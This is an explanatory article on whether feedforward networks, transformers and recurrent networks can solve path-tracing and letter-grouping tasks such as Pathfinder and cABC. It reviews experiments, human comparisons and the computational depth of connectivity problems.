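# Can feedforward networks and transformers trace paths, and does visual grouping need recurrence?

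## What are path-tracing tasks, and why might grouping need recurrence?

In a path-tracing task, the viewer decides whether two marks in a cluttered image lie on the same curve or object. Psychologists have used these tasks since the 1980s to study how people follow a line without moving their eyes. Computer vision researchers later adapted them to test artificial neural networks. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) built a version called Pathfinder in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*.

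A Pathfinder image is a small black square containing short white dashes. Some of the dashes line up into two long, winding curves, many more form short stubs, and two white circles sit at ends of the long curves. The task is to decide whether the circles are on the same curve or on different ones. Linsley and colleagues compare this to reading a subway map, and people find it easy.

Answering requires perceptual grouping, the joining of separate image elements into one contour, surface or object. Vision needs grouping because it starts from fragments. *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision* (Roelfsema and Houtkamp, 2011) explains that a neuron in the lower visual areas of the brain responds only to what falls in its receptive field, a small region of the scene that might contain one short piece of edge. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century worked out rules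 of thumb for which pieces go together: those that lie close to each other, look alike, touch, or continue one another's line. The dashes of a Pathfinder curve never touch, so viewers group them mostly by the last rule, good continuation.

### Detecting a contour and telling two apart

Contour integration is the grouping of aligned edge elements into one extended contour. Its classic test is a display called the snake in the grass. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic (2025), in *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery*, showed observers a field of small striped patches for half a second. Seven patches followed a common path, and the others pointed in random directions. The observers reported whether the path lay to the left or the right. The usual explanation for contour integration is that each element has an "association field" around it, a region within which it links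 with others that are similar, close and suitably aligned.

Finding a snake is a different job from telling two snakes apart. In the grass display only one set of patches lines up, so a sign of alignment on one side settles the answer. A Pathfinder image contains two long curves whatever the right answer is, and every dash in them has a well-aligned neighbour. Noticing alignment gets the viewer nowhere, since what counts is which dashes belong with which. Path tracing, deciding whether two points lie on the same curve, can therefore require following the curve from one point to the other. (The names invite confusion: Roelfsema and Houtkamp, like others before 2018, use "pathfinder" for the snake display, which is a detection task.)

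People seem to follow the curve. In *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines*, Ullman (1996) describes a 1986 experiment he ran with Jolicoeur and Mackay, in which viewers looked at a small X on one of two curves and judged whether a second X lay on the same curve. The Xs were always 1.8 degrees of visual angle apart in a straight line, but the distance between them along the curve increased in steps of 2.2 degrees. Response times rose roughly linearly with the distance along the curve. The display lasted 250 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to follow the curve, so the tracing must have been internal. No viewer reported scanning; they said they simply saw the answer.

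When one curve was red and the other green, the effect of distance almost disappeared. Viewers could compare the colours at the two Xs instead of tracing. Anyone who builds such tests needs to watch for shortcuts, which are cues like this one that give the right answer without the ability under test.

### How the images are built

Linsley and colleagues tried to keep shortcuts out of Pathfinder. A program draws each 150-by-150-pixel image. It places an invisible circle at random and runs a randomly tilted line through the centre. The two main paths start where the line crosses the circle, and the program extends them in turn, one dash at a time. Each new dash may bend away from the previous one, though small bends are more likely than sharp ones. It must also keep a minimum gap from every other dash, so that paths never touch or cross.

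Both main paths in an image have the same length, which is 6, 9 or 14 dashes depending on the dataset. Distractor paths, each a third as long as a main path, bring the total to 150 dashes. When the main paths are 6 dashes long, there are 69 distractors of two dashes each. The program puts the two white circles at the two ends of one main path in a positive image, and one circle on each main path in a negative image.

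The second main path ensures that every image has two circles and two long-path ends without a circle, so neither a lone circle nor a loose end reveals the answer. The invisible circle keeps the main paths near each other. If they could start anywhere, the white circles in negative images would tend to lie farther apart, and a network could classify images by distance alone. Each of the three datasets has a million images, 90% of them for training, and guessing is right about half the time.

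*Learning compact generalizable neural representations supporting perceptual grouping* (2020) introduced a variant called MarkedLong. Each quarter of the image contains one path. Three of the paths are 12 segments long and the fourth is 18. One segment is red, and the task is to decide whether it belongs to the long path.

Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, designed the "cluttered ABC" (cABC) task so that following a smooth line would not help. The viewer must judge whether two markers fall on the same letter. To make each image, a program takes two letters in a plain font, rotates, scales and shears them, warps their outlines, and breaks them into blocks five pixels wide, which it shifts slightly. It places the letters so close together that their strokes often overlap, then adds the markers. Where two white strokes cross, nothing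 nearby reliably shows which way either one continues, so a viewer who simply follows connected white pixels will run from one letter into the other. Telling the strokes apart requires some knowledge of the overall shape of letters such as A or F.

In the easy version of cABC, both letters are rotated, scaled and sheared in the same way, and their relative position hardly varies. In the hard version, the program picks these settings separately for each letter, and their relative position varies widely. Individual letters vary equally at every difficulty level, so only the variety of overlaps increases. Kim and colleagues also made control versions in which the letters never touched or differed in brightness, and none of their networks had trouble with those. This is good evidence that the difficulty comes from the overlap, as they intended.

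### Why stored templates run out

The simplest recogniser is a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, with no loops. Early units respond to bits of edge, and later units respond to combinations of the features that earlier ones detect. The brain also has feedforward connections. Roelfsema and Houtkamp give the example of neurons high in the visual system that fire for a face only if the eyes, nose and mouth are all in their proper places. Such neurons group the parts of a face by being tuned to the whole, and they do this quickly and across the whole scene at once.

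Tuned units work well for faces because faces resemble one another, but the number of possible path shapes grows exponentially with path length. Suppose each new dash could only bend left, go straight or bend right. A path of 6 dashes would then have 3^5 = 243 possible shapes, one of 9 dashes would have 6,561, and one of 14 would have about 1.6 million, not counting its starting position or direction. Real Pathfinder paths bend by any angle within a range, so the true numbers are far larger. A network that kept one template per shape would need more templates for the 14-dash dataset than the dataset has images.

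People see at a glance whether two Xs lie on the same curve. Well before Pathfinder existed, Ullman argued that they cannot be doing this with a fixed array of detectors for every possible pair of Xs on every possible curve. Roelfsema and Houtkamp point out that there are more possible objects than neurons in the visual cortex. The brain can instead represent a curve as a set of active edge neurons, one for each piece. But if two curves are in view, the edge neurons for both are active together, and the pattern no longer shows which piece belongs to which curve. Kim and colleagues extend the argument to cABC, where overlapping strokes form arbitrary junctions and a feedforward network has to learn a great many templates to tell real junctions from accidental ones.

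This is an argument against recognising shapes by looking them up in memory, so it applies to feedforward networks only to the extent that they work that way. Ullman notes that a set of shapes can be far too large to memorise and still be easy to test for if its members share a regularity that a procedure can exploit, as connected curves do.

### Label spreading

The procedure marks one element and spreads the mark to linked neighbours, step by step, until the whole object is marked. Ullman calls a version of this for surfaces "coloring". It needs only local operations, since a unit switches on if any of its neighbours is on, unless there is a boundary at the unit's own location.

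For a dashed curve the rule could run as follows. Let a(i) be 1 if there is a dash at location i and 0 if there is none, and let m(i, t) be 1 if that location carries the mark after t steps. Then

m(i, t+1) = a(i) × max m(j, t),

where j runs over i itself and the neighbours whose dashes line up with it. Start with the mark on the dash beside one white circle. After one step the next dash has it, and after thirteen steps it has reached the far end of a 14-dash path. If the dash beside the other circle now carries the mark, the answer is yes. The distractors stay unmarked because no chain of aligned dashes leads to them. The same small rule serves for every curve, including shapes that nobody has ever drawn. What grows with the length of the path is the number of steps, and the growth is linear.

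Roelfsema and Houtkamp propose that the visual cortex does something very similar, using a raised firing rate as the mark. In their scheme, the raised rate can pass only between neurons that the image has already activated. A neuron firing at 40 spikes per second might go up to 60, while a silent one stays silent. They cite recordings that Roelfsema made with Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse from monkeys tracing a curve. Neurons in the primary visual cortex began to respond about 40 milliseconds after the image appeared, equally for the target curve and for a distractor. The response to the target curve became stronger only at around 140 milliseconds, and this difference appeared later in neurons whose receptive fields lay farther along the curve.

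The steps need not all be one dash long. People trace faster when the curves are far apart. Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026), in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, model this with a network that spreads the label at four spatial scales, taking long steps where there is room and short ones where a distractor is close. So the number of dashes in a curve is only a rough guide to how many steps the tracing takes.

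A rule that has to run many times suggests a recurrent network, which contains cycles and updates its units several times for a single image. Two kinds of recurrent connection matter for grouping. Horizontal connections join units in the same layer or cortical area, as when a neuron that responds to one piece of a line boosts the neuron that responds to the next piece. They are the natural way to spread a label along a curve. Top-down connections run from a higher layer or area to a lower one. If a high-level unit has recognised an F, it can strengthen the low-level units for the strokes of that F, which helps separate the letter from overlapping shapes. Roelfsema and Houtkamp point to an experiment by Vecera and Farah, on which cABC was modelled. People were faster to judge whether two marks lay on the same letter when the letters were upright than when they were upside down, which suggests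 that familiarity with a shape helps people group its parts.

Linsley and colleagues built a trainable model of horizontal recurrence, the hGRU (horizontal gated recurrent unit). It is a single layer whose units influence their neighbours through learned connections for up to eight rounds per image. It handled all three path lengths.

### Feedforward networks with many layers

Brains have many recurrent connections, but *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) noted that the most successful artificial vision models up to then were feedforward. Two feedforward designs matter most for path tracing.

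A residual network, or ResNet, is a very deep stack of blocks that each add a correction to the representation they receive. A block that receives x outputs x + F(x), where F is the function it has learned. For example, a block that detects two dashes in line can add a signal that they belong together and leave the rest of the representation unchanged. A block with no correction to make passes x on unchanged, which helps make it possible to train networks with a hundred or more layers. The deepest ResNet that Linsley and colleagues tried had 152 layers, and it also solved Pathfinder at every length, but with many more parameters.

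A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and connects them by self-attention. Each layer compares every patch's features with those of every other patch, turns the degrees of match into weights, and uses them to add a weighted mixture of the other patches' contents to each patch. A patch showing the tip of a dog's tail can thus draw on a distant patch showing the head in a single layer. Although these links resemble horizontal connections, the network that classifies the image is still feedforward, because information passes from one layer to the next and never returns to an earlier unit.

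Such networks have become a problem for recurrent processing theory (RPT), a theory of consciousness developed by Victor Lamme, who also recorded from the monkeys in the tracing experiments. RPT identifies conscious seeing with recurrent processing in sensory cortex. According to the theory, the first feedforward sweep through the visual areas can pick out features and even categorise objects without the person consciously seeing anything. Perceptual grouping, in this account, comes later and is achieved by recurrent activity.

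If grouping needs recurrence, the theory can explain what recurrence does for vision that a feedforward sweep could not. A network with no cycles that groups as well as people do appears to remove that explanation, but whether it does depends partly on how the network groups. The label-spreading rule requires a repeated step, but it doesn't require a cycle, because a stack of fourteen layers can repeat the step as well as one layer can over fourteen rounds.

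## How did feedforward and recurrent networks compare on Pathfinder and cABC?

In 2018, Linsley and colleagues trained more than twenty networks on Pathfinder, and most of the feedforward ones failed on the longest paths. The following year, Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison with far fewer images and added cABC. The feedforward networks that did well on one task did badly on the other. Much of the evidence that grouping is hard for feedforward networks comes from these two studies.

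### One update of the hGRU

The hGRU's first layer scans the image with 25 small filters, 24 of which start out tuned to edges at 12 orientations. This produces a map of edges, X, with 25 numbers for every location in the image, one per filter or "channel". X stays fixed while the network runs. The network also keeps a running state, H2, with the same layout as X, and updates it each round in four stages: gain, inhibition, excitation and mix.

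The gain controls how much of the old state takes part in the round:

G1[t] = σ(U1 ∗ H2[t−1] + b1)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which applies the same weights at every location. The network learns U1 and b1 during training, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A gain of 0 blocks all of a unit's old activity from entering the round, and a gain of 1 lets all of it in.

The inhibition stage works out how the neighbours affect each unit and subtracts that from the edge signal:

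C1[t] = W ∗ (G1[t] × H2[t−1])

H1[t] = tanh(X − C1[t] × (α × H2[t−1] + μ))

W holds the horizontal connections. Its 15-by-15-pixel window links each unit to others up to seven pixels away on every side. The learned number μ sets the strength of a plain subtraction. The α term makes the subtraction grow with the unit's own activity, like the "shunting" inhibition in models of the visual cortex. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

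Excitation applies W a second time, now to H1, and produces a proposed new state N:

C2[t] = W ∗ H1[t]

N[t] = tanh(κ × H1[t] + β × C2[t] + ω × H1[t] × C2[t])

The learned weights κ, β and ω apply to the unit's own activity, the input from its neighbours, and the product of the two. The product is close to zero unless the unit and its neighbours are both active. The network can use the product to imitate the factor a(i) in the label-spreading rule, which lets a mark pass only to a location that contains a dash.

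The mix then decides how far to replace the old state with the proposed one:

G2[t] = σ(U2 ∗ H1[t] + b2)

H2[t] = η[t] × ((1 − G2[t]) × H2[t−1] + G2[t] × N[t])

Suppose a unit's old state is 0.2, its proposed state is 0.8 and its mix is 0.75. Ignoring η, the new state is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. The factor η[t], one learned number per round, keeps training stable. After the last round, a readout layer takes the strongest response anywhere in the image for each of the two possible answers and classifies the image from those two numbers.

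The names "inhibition" and "excitation" come from the neuroscience model that the hGRU extends. In the standard hGRU, training can give the weights either sign, so the "inhibition" stage may not suppress anything. Linsley and colleagues built a version in which one stage could only suppress and the other could only excite, and it also solved Pathfinder.

Each round uses W twice, so a signal can travel up to 14 pixels per round. Longer paths need more rounds, but adding rounds adds almost no parameters because every round uses the same W. W has about 73,000 independent weights, since the connection between any two channels is the same in both directions.

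Linsley and colleagues trained hGRUs with 4, 6 and 8 rounds. Four rounds were enough for 6-dash paths, six for 9-dash paths and eight for 14-dash paths. This fits the idea that the network spreads a label along the curve, and resembles how people take longer over longer curves. However, the steps between settings were coarse, and four rounds was the shortest run tested, so the 6-dash paths may need fewer.

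After training, the horizontal connections looked much like association fields. Units tended to excite others in line with them and inhibit those at right angles. Linsley and colleagues also trained an hGRU on photographs, tuned it on displays like the snake in the grass, and compared its performance with published human results. Both the network and the people did worse as the gaps between elements widened, but the human data came from only two observers.

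Recurrence alone was not enough to solve Pathfinder. A standard gated recurrent unit (GRU) did worse than the hGRU, even with the same eight rounds and the same connection width. hGRUs without the plain terms or without the product terms in the equations above also did worse than the full hGRU. A GRU with two layers of convolution, built to test whether two processing stages were all that mattered, improved on the 6-dash paths but failed on the longer ones. The 2018 results therefore support one particular recurrent circuit more than recurrent networks in general.

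### Feedforward networks in 2018

To compare designs fairly, Linsley and colleagues gave most of the networks the same first layer and readout and changed only the layers between them. They trained each network on 900,000 images per path length, going through the images twice, and kept the best of five runs.

The comparison included 15 feedforward middle sections, made from five designs with one, three or five layers each. Three designs used filters 10, 15 and 20 pixels wide, with fewer filters at larger widths so that each single-layer version had about as many parameters as the hGRU. The fourth used filters that skip pixels to cover a larger area. The fifth let every location draw on every other location in a single step, much as self-attention does.

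The single-layer networks beat chance only on 6-dash paths. With three layers, all but the design with the narrowest filters could handle 9 dashes, but none did well on 14. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with the widest filters came close to solving the 14-dash dataset, and it learned slowly. The two designs meant to bring in distant context made no clear difference. That is a little surprising for the design that connected every location to every other, but access to the far end of a path evidently wasn't enough for it to work out which dashes led there.

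Linsley and colleagues also trained deeper feedforward networks, ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, for four passes through the images. Only the 152-layer network solved all three path lengths. It had nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the hGRU and learned the 14-dash task more slowly.

Three other feedforward networks, all encoder-decoders, also reached high accuracy at every length. An encoder-decoder shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then expands it into a full-size map. Engineers designed these three to label every pixel, a task closer to Pathfinder than naming the main object in a photograph. The fully convolutional network (FCN) combines maps from several levels of the encoder. SegNet records where the strongest responses were before the image shrank and puts them back in the same places. U-Net adds the encoder's detailed maps to the decoder's coarser ones as it expands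 the image. The FCN had 200 times as many parameters as the hGRU, the U-Net more than 350 times and SegNet 400 times. The U-Net learned nearly as quickly as the hGRU.

These multiples are for off-the-shelf networks, but a smaller U-Net also worked. When Linsley and colleagues cut the U-Net to a fifth of its parameters, which left roughly 70 times as many as the hGRU has, it still solved the 14-dash task. With a tenth of them, it began to struggle. The 152-layer ResNet with half its parameters could still solve the 6- and 9-dash datasets, but it failed on the 14-dash one.

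Four feedforward networks in the 2018 study could do the hardest version of the task. Linsley and colleagues described depth as an inefficient solution, which is a fair reading of their results. Their broader claim that Pathfinder exposes a "computational deficiency" of feedforward networks fits those results less well.

### Two tasks and a small supply of images

With hundreds of thousands of training images, a large network may do well even if its design suits the task badly, so Kim and colleagues limited the number of images. In pilot runs on the easy versions of the tasks, they found that 60,000 images for Pathfinder and 45,000 for cABC were the fewest that took every network past 90% accuracy. They held back a tenth of these images for testing. They used the same numbers at the harder levels, so that a network whose design did not suit the task would fall behind as the images became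 more varied.

The main recurrent network, the TD+H-CNN, combined top-down and horizontal connections, using a relative of the hGRU for both. Near the input, horizontal connections spanning 15 pixels linked neighbouring units. The signal then passed up through several layers to a coarse, high-level map and back down to the resolution of the first layer. There the high-level activity could suppress parts of the low-level activity, then strengthen what was left. The whole loop ran eight times per image.

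Kim and colleagues then removed connections to see what each kind contributed. The H-CNN kept only the horizontal connections, and the TD-CNN kept only the top-down ones. The BU-CNN ("bottom-up") had neither and processed each image in a single pass. They trained these networks, along with three ResNets and a U-Net, separately on each task and difficulty level.

| Network | Pathfinder | cABC |
|---|---|---|
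| TD+H-CNN | Solved at all levels | Solved at all levels |
| H-CNN | Solved at all levels | Struggled even at the easy level |
| TD-CNN | Got worse as paths grew longer | Solved at all levels |
| BU-CNN | Struggled | Struggled |
| ResNet-18 | Struggled with long paths | Solved at all levels |
| ResNet-50 | Solved at all levels | Failed at the hard level |
| ResNet-152 | Solved at all levels | Failed at the hard level |
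| U-Net | Struggled with long paths | Solved at all levels |

The most informative result is that the H-CNN and the TD-CNN succeeded on different tasks. The H-CNN's horizontal connections were enough to follow a curve, and the TD-CNN's top-down connections were enough to separate two overlapping letters, but neither could replace the other. Pictures of the networks' activity are consistent with this. In the H-CNN, changes in activity moved along the target path round by round while activity for the clutter faded. In the TD-CNN, activity strengthened across the whole target letter at once and weakened for the other letter.

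Kim and colleagues found the same split when they replaced their recurrent unit with either of two standard ones, the GRU and the LSTM (long short-term memory). In this test, each image had one marker, and the networks had to pick out every pixel of the marked object. All three kinds of unit could pick out paths with horizontal connections and letters with top-down connections, but none could pick out paths with top-down connections or letters with horizontal ones. The split therefore did not depend on the special design of their unit, although the standard units scored lower.

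The BU-CNN's failure is less informative because removing the horizontal connections also took away its wide view of the image, and running it once took away seven of its eight rounds of processing. Its poor results could come from the lack of recurrence, the narrow filters or the small number of steps. Kim and colleagues showed that the number of rounds mattered for the other two networks, since an H-CNN that ran once could not solve Pathfinder and a TD-CNN that ran once could not solve cABC.

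The ordinary feedforward networks needed many layers to trace long paths, but the deep ResNets overfitted on cABC, learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. With four times as many training images, ResNet-50 solved hard cABC, but ResNet-152 still failed.

Kim and colleagues also tried to improve ResNet-18's performance on Pathfinder by widening its layers until it had about as many parameters as ResNet-50. It did better but was still far behind ResNet-50. Evidently, ResNet-50's extra layers helped in a way that widening the existing layers could not.

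The U-Net is hard to place in a comparison of feedforward and recurrent networks because its decoder sends coarse, high-level information back to a detailed map. Kim and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a network with one step of top-down feedback, which may be why it did well on cABC. It solved the 14-dash Pathfinder task in 2018 with 900,000 images but struggled in 2019 with 54,000, so its performance probably depended a good deal on the number of images.

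### Why ResNet-50 failed once and then succeeded

ResNet-50 did the opposite. It failed on Pathfinder in 2018 and succeeded in 2019 with about a seventeenth as many training images.

The ResNet-50 that succeeded in Kim and colleagues' 2019 study had less training overall than the ResNets in Linsley and colleagues' 2018 study, so longer training does not seem to explain its success. Both groups updated their networks after every 32 images. Linsley and colleagues went through 900,000 images four times, for 4 × 900,000 / 32 = 112,500 updates. Kim and colleagues went through 54,000 images up to 48 times, for at most 48 × 54,000 / 32 = 81,000 updates. Their ResNet-50 did, however, see each image many more times.

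Tuning is a more likely reason. Linsley and colleagues used one learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates spanning a factor of a thousand, ran each from five random starts, and kept the best of the 20 runs. A learning rate that is too high can stop a deep network from learning a task it could otherwise learn. The two studies also cite different versions of the ResNet design. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

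The 2018 finding that only a 152-layer ResNet could solve Pathfinder did not hold up, because a third as many layers were enough under a different training recipe. It is therefore risky to attribute any failure in these studies to the network's design, particularly the failures from 2018, when each network was trained with one learning rate and a short, fixed schedule.

### Mistakes in common with people

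The images that are hard for one network may differ from those that are hard for another, even if both are equally accurate. Kim and colleagues used this difference to test which of the successful networks behaved most like people. They recruited 648 people online, 324 for each task. After some practice, each person judged 90 images, with a time limit of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for Pathfinder or up to 1.6 seconds for cABC. People did well on both tasks, and their accuracy did not fall significantly as the images became harder.

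Across the hard-level images, Kim and colleagues correlated the share of people who got each image right with the strength of each network's response to it. They divided this correlation by the agreement between two random halves of the human group, since no network can be expected to match people better than people match each other. They call the result "explained variance", although the calculation they describe is a ratio of correlations.

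On Pathfinder, the recurrent H-CNN scored 0.721 and the full TD+H-CNN 0.618, while the feedforward ResNet-152 scored 0.426 and ResNet-50 0.234. The recurrent networks also scored higher on cABC, with 0.633 for the TD+H-CNN and 0.538 for the TD-CNN, compared with 0.324 for the U-Net and 0.249 for ResNet-18. They still scored higher when Kim and colleagues corrected for differences in accuracy.

How well a network matches human errors is better evidence about human vision than its accuracy. ResNet-50 and the H-CNN are about equally accurate on Pathfinder, but they plainly aren't equally good models of a person doing the task. However, the experiment put people under time pressure, and someone tracing step by step would fail to finish long or winding paths. A network that becomes less certain as paths wind further would match those errors whether or not it was recurrent. ResNet-152 also scored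 far higher than ResNet-50, so feedforward networks vary a lot on this measure. It would be useful to test a feedforward network built to spread labels.

### V1Net and MarkedLong

In *Learning compact generalizable neural representations supporting perceptual grouping*, Veerabadran and de Sa tested V1Net, another small recurrent network with horizontal connections, on MarkedLong, the task with the red segment. V1Net has separate connections for excitation, subtraction and scaling activity down, and it runs for five rounds.

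They trained 15 networks on MarkedLong and on Pathfinder with 9-dash paths. None of the plain feedforward networks with three to seven layers matched the recurrent V1Net on MarkedLong, though two of the seven-layer ones did on Pathfinder. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older 16-layer design without residual connections, matched V1Net on both tasks, but these feedforward networks had about 1,000 times as many parameters. Their accuracy also rose about as quickly during training, so V1Net had no advantage in data efficiency here.

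Veerabadran and de Sa then tested whether the networks had learned something about contours in general. They froze the image-processing layers of networks trained on MarkedLong and retrained only the output layers and some scaling factors on Pathfinder. The plain networks with up to seven layers failed, including those that had solved MarkedLong. V1Net passed, as did all three large feedforward networks, including ResNet-18. What these networks had learned from finding the long path also helped them decide whether two circles were on the same path. However, the Pathfinder images had only 9 dashes, so the result doesn't show whether the same would hold for the 14-dash paths on which ResNet-18 had struggled in the earlier work.

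### Later tests of the recurrent networks

The hGRU had weaknesses too. Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020), in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, trained one for six rounds to highlight the marked path in 14-dash images, which it did almost perfectly. When they ran the same network for 40 rounds, it no longer highlighted the path correctly. It had learned to produce the answer at round six but could not maintain it.

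Standard training also stores the activity from every round, and six rounds filled the graphics cards' memory. As a result, an hGRU trained this way did poorly on paths of 20 and 25 dashes. Adding a penalty that pushed the network towards a stable final state made the network keep its answer. Combining this penalty with a training method whose memory use does not grow with the number of rounds also let the hGRU learn the longer paths.

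Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. They trained the networks on a mixture of 9-, 14- and 18-dash paths and tested them on 21- and 24-dash paths. Their best network, LocRNN, has two groups of horizontally connected units and runs for a number of rounds that depends on the image. It classified 92.9% of the 21-dash images and 85.8% of the 24-dash images correctly, and it generally ran for more rounds on longer paths. A version of the hGRU learned the task from only one of three random starts, and that run scored 64.2% and 58.4%.

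A 30-layer ResNet was at chance on the longer paths, but it had not learned the shorter paths either, so this result does not test whether feedforward networks can extend what they have learned. A recurrent version of the same ResNet, which used one set of weights at every layer, also failed. At this size, then, recurrence did not help without gates that control what the network keeps and what it replaces. The hGRU, LocRNN and V1Net all have such gates, so recurrence alone does not explain their results.

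Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the comparison, but none repeats it. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) tested S4, a recurrent network with stacked layers, on a version of Pathfinder that presents small images as sequences of pixels. With the total number of parameters fixed, accuracy rose from 85.3% with two layers to 96.7% with eight. A recurrent network can therefore still gain from depth, at least when it has to read an image as a sequence.

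*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) provides the strongest recent support for recurrence, though on tasks other than Pathfinder and cABC. Several networks received the same series of small glimpses of an image and had to keep track of a changing state. Only recurrent networks with nonlinear updates still succeeded on problems longer than those in training. Transformers failed, as did Mamba and xLSTM, two newer recurrent designs that the paper classed as linear. Large vision-language models trained on problems of a given length did well at that length but failed on longer ones.

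Ordinary path following also still seems difficult for some models in use. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model, dropped sharply when other lines ran close to the target, but barely changed when unconnected shapes were in the same places. By contrast, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) emphasizes large-scale training data more than network design.

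### Efficiency and flexibility

Kim and colleagues concluded that their work adds to the evidence that recurrent circuits are "necessary to explain complex visual recognition processes". Their comparison with people gives some support to this as a claim about the brain. But their own results contradict the idea that the tasks require recurrence, because ResNet-50, a feedforward network, solved Pathfinder at every length with the original number of training images and hard cABC with four times as many.

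The experiments do show that the right recurrent connections make grouping easier to learn. The TD+H-CNN learned both tasks from small training sets with less than a tenth of the parameters of the ResNets and the U-Net, and its depth did not have to be chosen to suit the task. Choosing a ResNet for both tasks would have required knowing in advance that deeper ResNets do better on Pathfinder but worse on cABC when images are scarce. The TD+H-CNN's flexibility would matter to a brain that has to group many kinds of things with one set of connections.

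The size of the advantage is less clear. ResNet-152 has 1,000 times as many parameters as the hGRU, but the lack of recurrence alone cannot explain that gap. Writing out eight rounds of the hGRU as eight layers with separate weights would multiply its parameters by about eight at most. The rest of the gap comes from using a network designed to recognise objects in photographs. When Linsley, Ashok and colleagues gave each round of a six-round hGRU its own weights, the resulting feedforward network had only three times as many parameters. It also did worse, scoring 0.78 for overlap with the correct path, compared with 0.98 for the original.

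## How much depth does tracing a path require?

A Pathfinder image can be treated as a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. Each dash is a node, and two dashes are linked if one is a good continuation of the other. The white circles are on the same path if a chain of links connects them. Checking for such a chain is a problem called graph connectivity, and computer scientists have long studied how much of the work a machine can do in parallel and how much it has to do in sequence. The sequential part determines the computational depth a feedforward network needs, which is the number of successive nonlinear steps between input and output.

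A network also has to find the dashes and work out which ones line up, but that should take the same few layers however long the path is. This step is much harder in cABC because the letters overlap. Layer counts are therefore easiest to work out for Pathfinder, assuming the links between dashes are already known.

### Connectedness and perceptrons

The central problem in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* is closely related: whether a simple neural network can detect whether a figure is all in one piece. The network they studied, as Wang (2000) describes it in *On Connectedness*, has a grid of input pixels called the retina, a layer of feature detectors that each sense some of the pixels, and an output unit that compares the weighted sum of the detectors' responses with a threshold. The "order" of a task is the smallest number k such that the network can solve it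 using detectors that each sense at most k pixels.

Minsky and Papert proved that the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels, which for a square image is the length of a side. A network whose detectors have a fixed maximum size therefore cannot determine connectedness in images of every size, whatever its weights.

Small detectors are enough, however, to tell whether a figure is in one piece if it has no holes, as Doroudi points out in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*. The number of black pixels, minus the number of adjacent black pairs, plus the number of two-by-two black blocks, equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. No detector has to sense more than four pixels to compute this. The rule doesn't help with Pathfinder, because an image has the same number of paths whichever answer is right.

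Wang notes that the theorem does not rule out a perceptron that detects connectedness on a retina of fixed size, since it could in principle store a template for every connected figure. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert considered another way to avoid tracing, by checking in parallel every curve that might separate the figure into two parts. They called this "superbly costly" and hoped that connectedness would help show how serial and parallel computation trade off in general.

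Their theorem covers networks with a single layer of detectors. According to Wang, they later claimed that more layers would not help with connectedness, and in 2000 Wang knew of no multilayer network that had learned the task. Wang's own solution was a recurrent network of oscillators, in which units on the same piece of a figure synchronize. The claim about extra layers was too pessimistic for networks that can have as many layers as the task requires.

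### Tracing fourteen dashes

A Pathfinder path of 14 dashes has 13 links between the dashes and a white circle at each end. If each layer passes a mark along one link, as in the label-spreading rule, the mark takes 13 layers to get from one circle to the other. If a different mark spreads from each circle at the same time, the two marks meet in the middle after 7 layers.

A layer with a wider kernel, the window from which each unit takes its input, might pass the mark along several links at once. If it covers k links, the path takes 13/k layers, rounded up. However, the layer then has to recognise which dashes in the window form a continuous stretch. If it does so with stored templates, and each dash again has three possible bends, the number of templates rises quickly:

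| Links covered per layer | Layers needed for 13 links | Possible shapes of each stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 81 |
| 7 | 2 | 2,187 |
| 13 | 1 | 1,594,323 |

This is one version of the trade-off that Minsky and Papert were looking for, and it is much better in the middle of the table than at the bottom. The hGRU used eight rounds for 14-dash paths, which would be consistent with a reach of about two links per round.

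With links between distant dashes, a network can do better still. Suppose that every dash can consult every other dash, wherever it is in the image. The network can then build long connections out of shorter ones:

1. At the start, record dashes i and j as connected if they have a direct link or are the same dash. Write this as B(i, j, 0) = 1, and put 0 for every other pair.
2. In each round, go through all pairs i and j at once. Set B(i, j, t+1) = 1 if there is some dash k for which B(i, k, t) = 1 and B(k, j, t) = 1.
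3. Stop once 2^t is at least the number of links in the longest path, and read off the value of B for the two dashes beside the circles.

At the start, the record connects dash 1 only to dash 2. After one round it connects dash 1 to dash 3, after two rounds to dash 5, and after three rounds to dash 9. In the fourth round it connects dash 1 to dash 14 through any of dashes 6 to 9, each of which is within eight links of both ends. The known connections double in length each round, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the path length. A path with 1,000 links would take 10 rounds, compared with 1,000 for a mark that moves one link at a time.

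Checking whether each pair of dashes connects through a midpoint takes a lot of memory and many comparisons. A Pathfinder image has 150 dashes, which make 22,500 ordered pairs, and each pair has 150 possible midpoints, so each round takes almost 3.4 million checks. Label spreading needs only one mark per dash.

If curves never branch, the network can use less memory by storing only two addresses for each dash, one in each direction along the curve. These begin as the addresses of the dash's immediate neighbours. In each round, the network looks up the dash at each address and replaces the address with the one stored there that leads farther along the curve. An address that already points to the end of the curve stays the same. After four rounds, the dash beside one circle has the address of the far end of its path, and the network only has to check for a circle there. This takes 300 addresses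 for the whole image. Self-attention is well suited to these lookups because it can match an address stored at one patch against every other patch. A convolution with a small window cannot look up such distant dashes.

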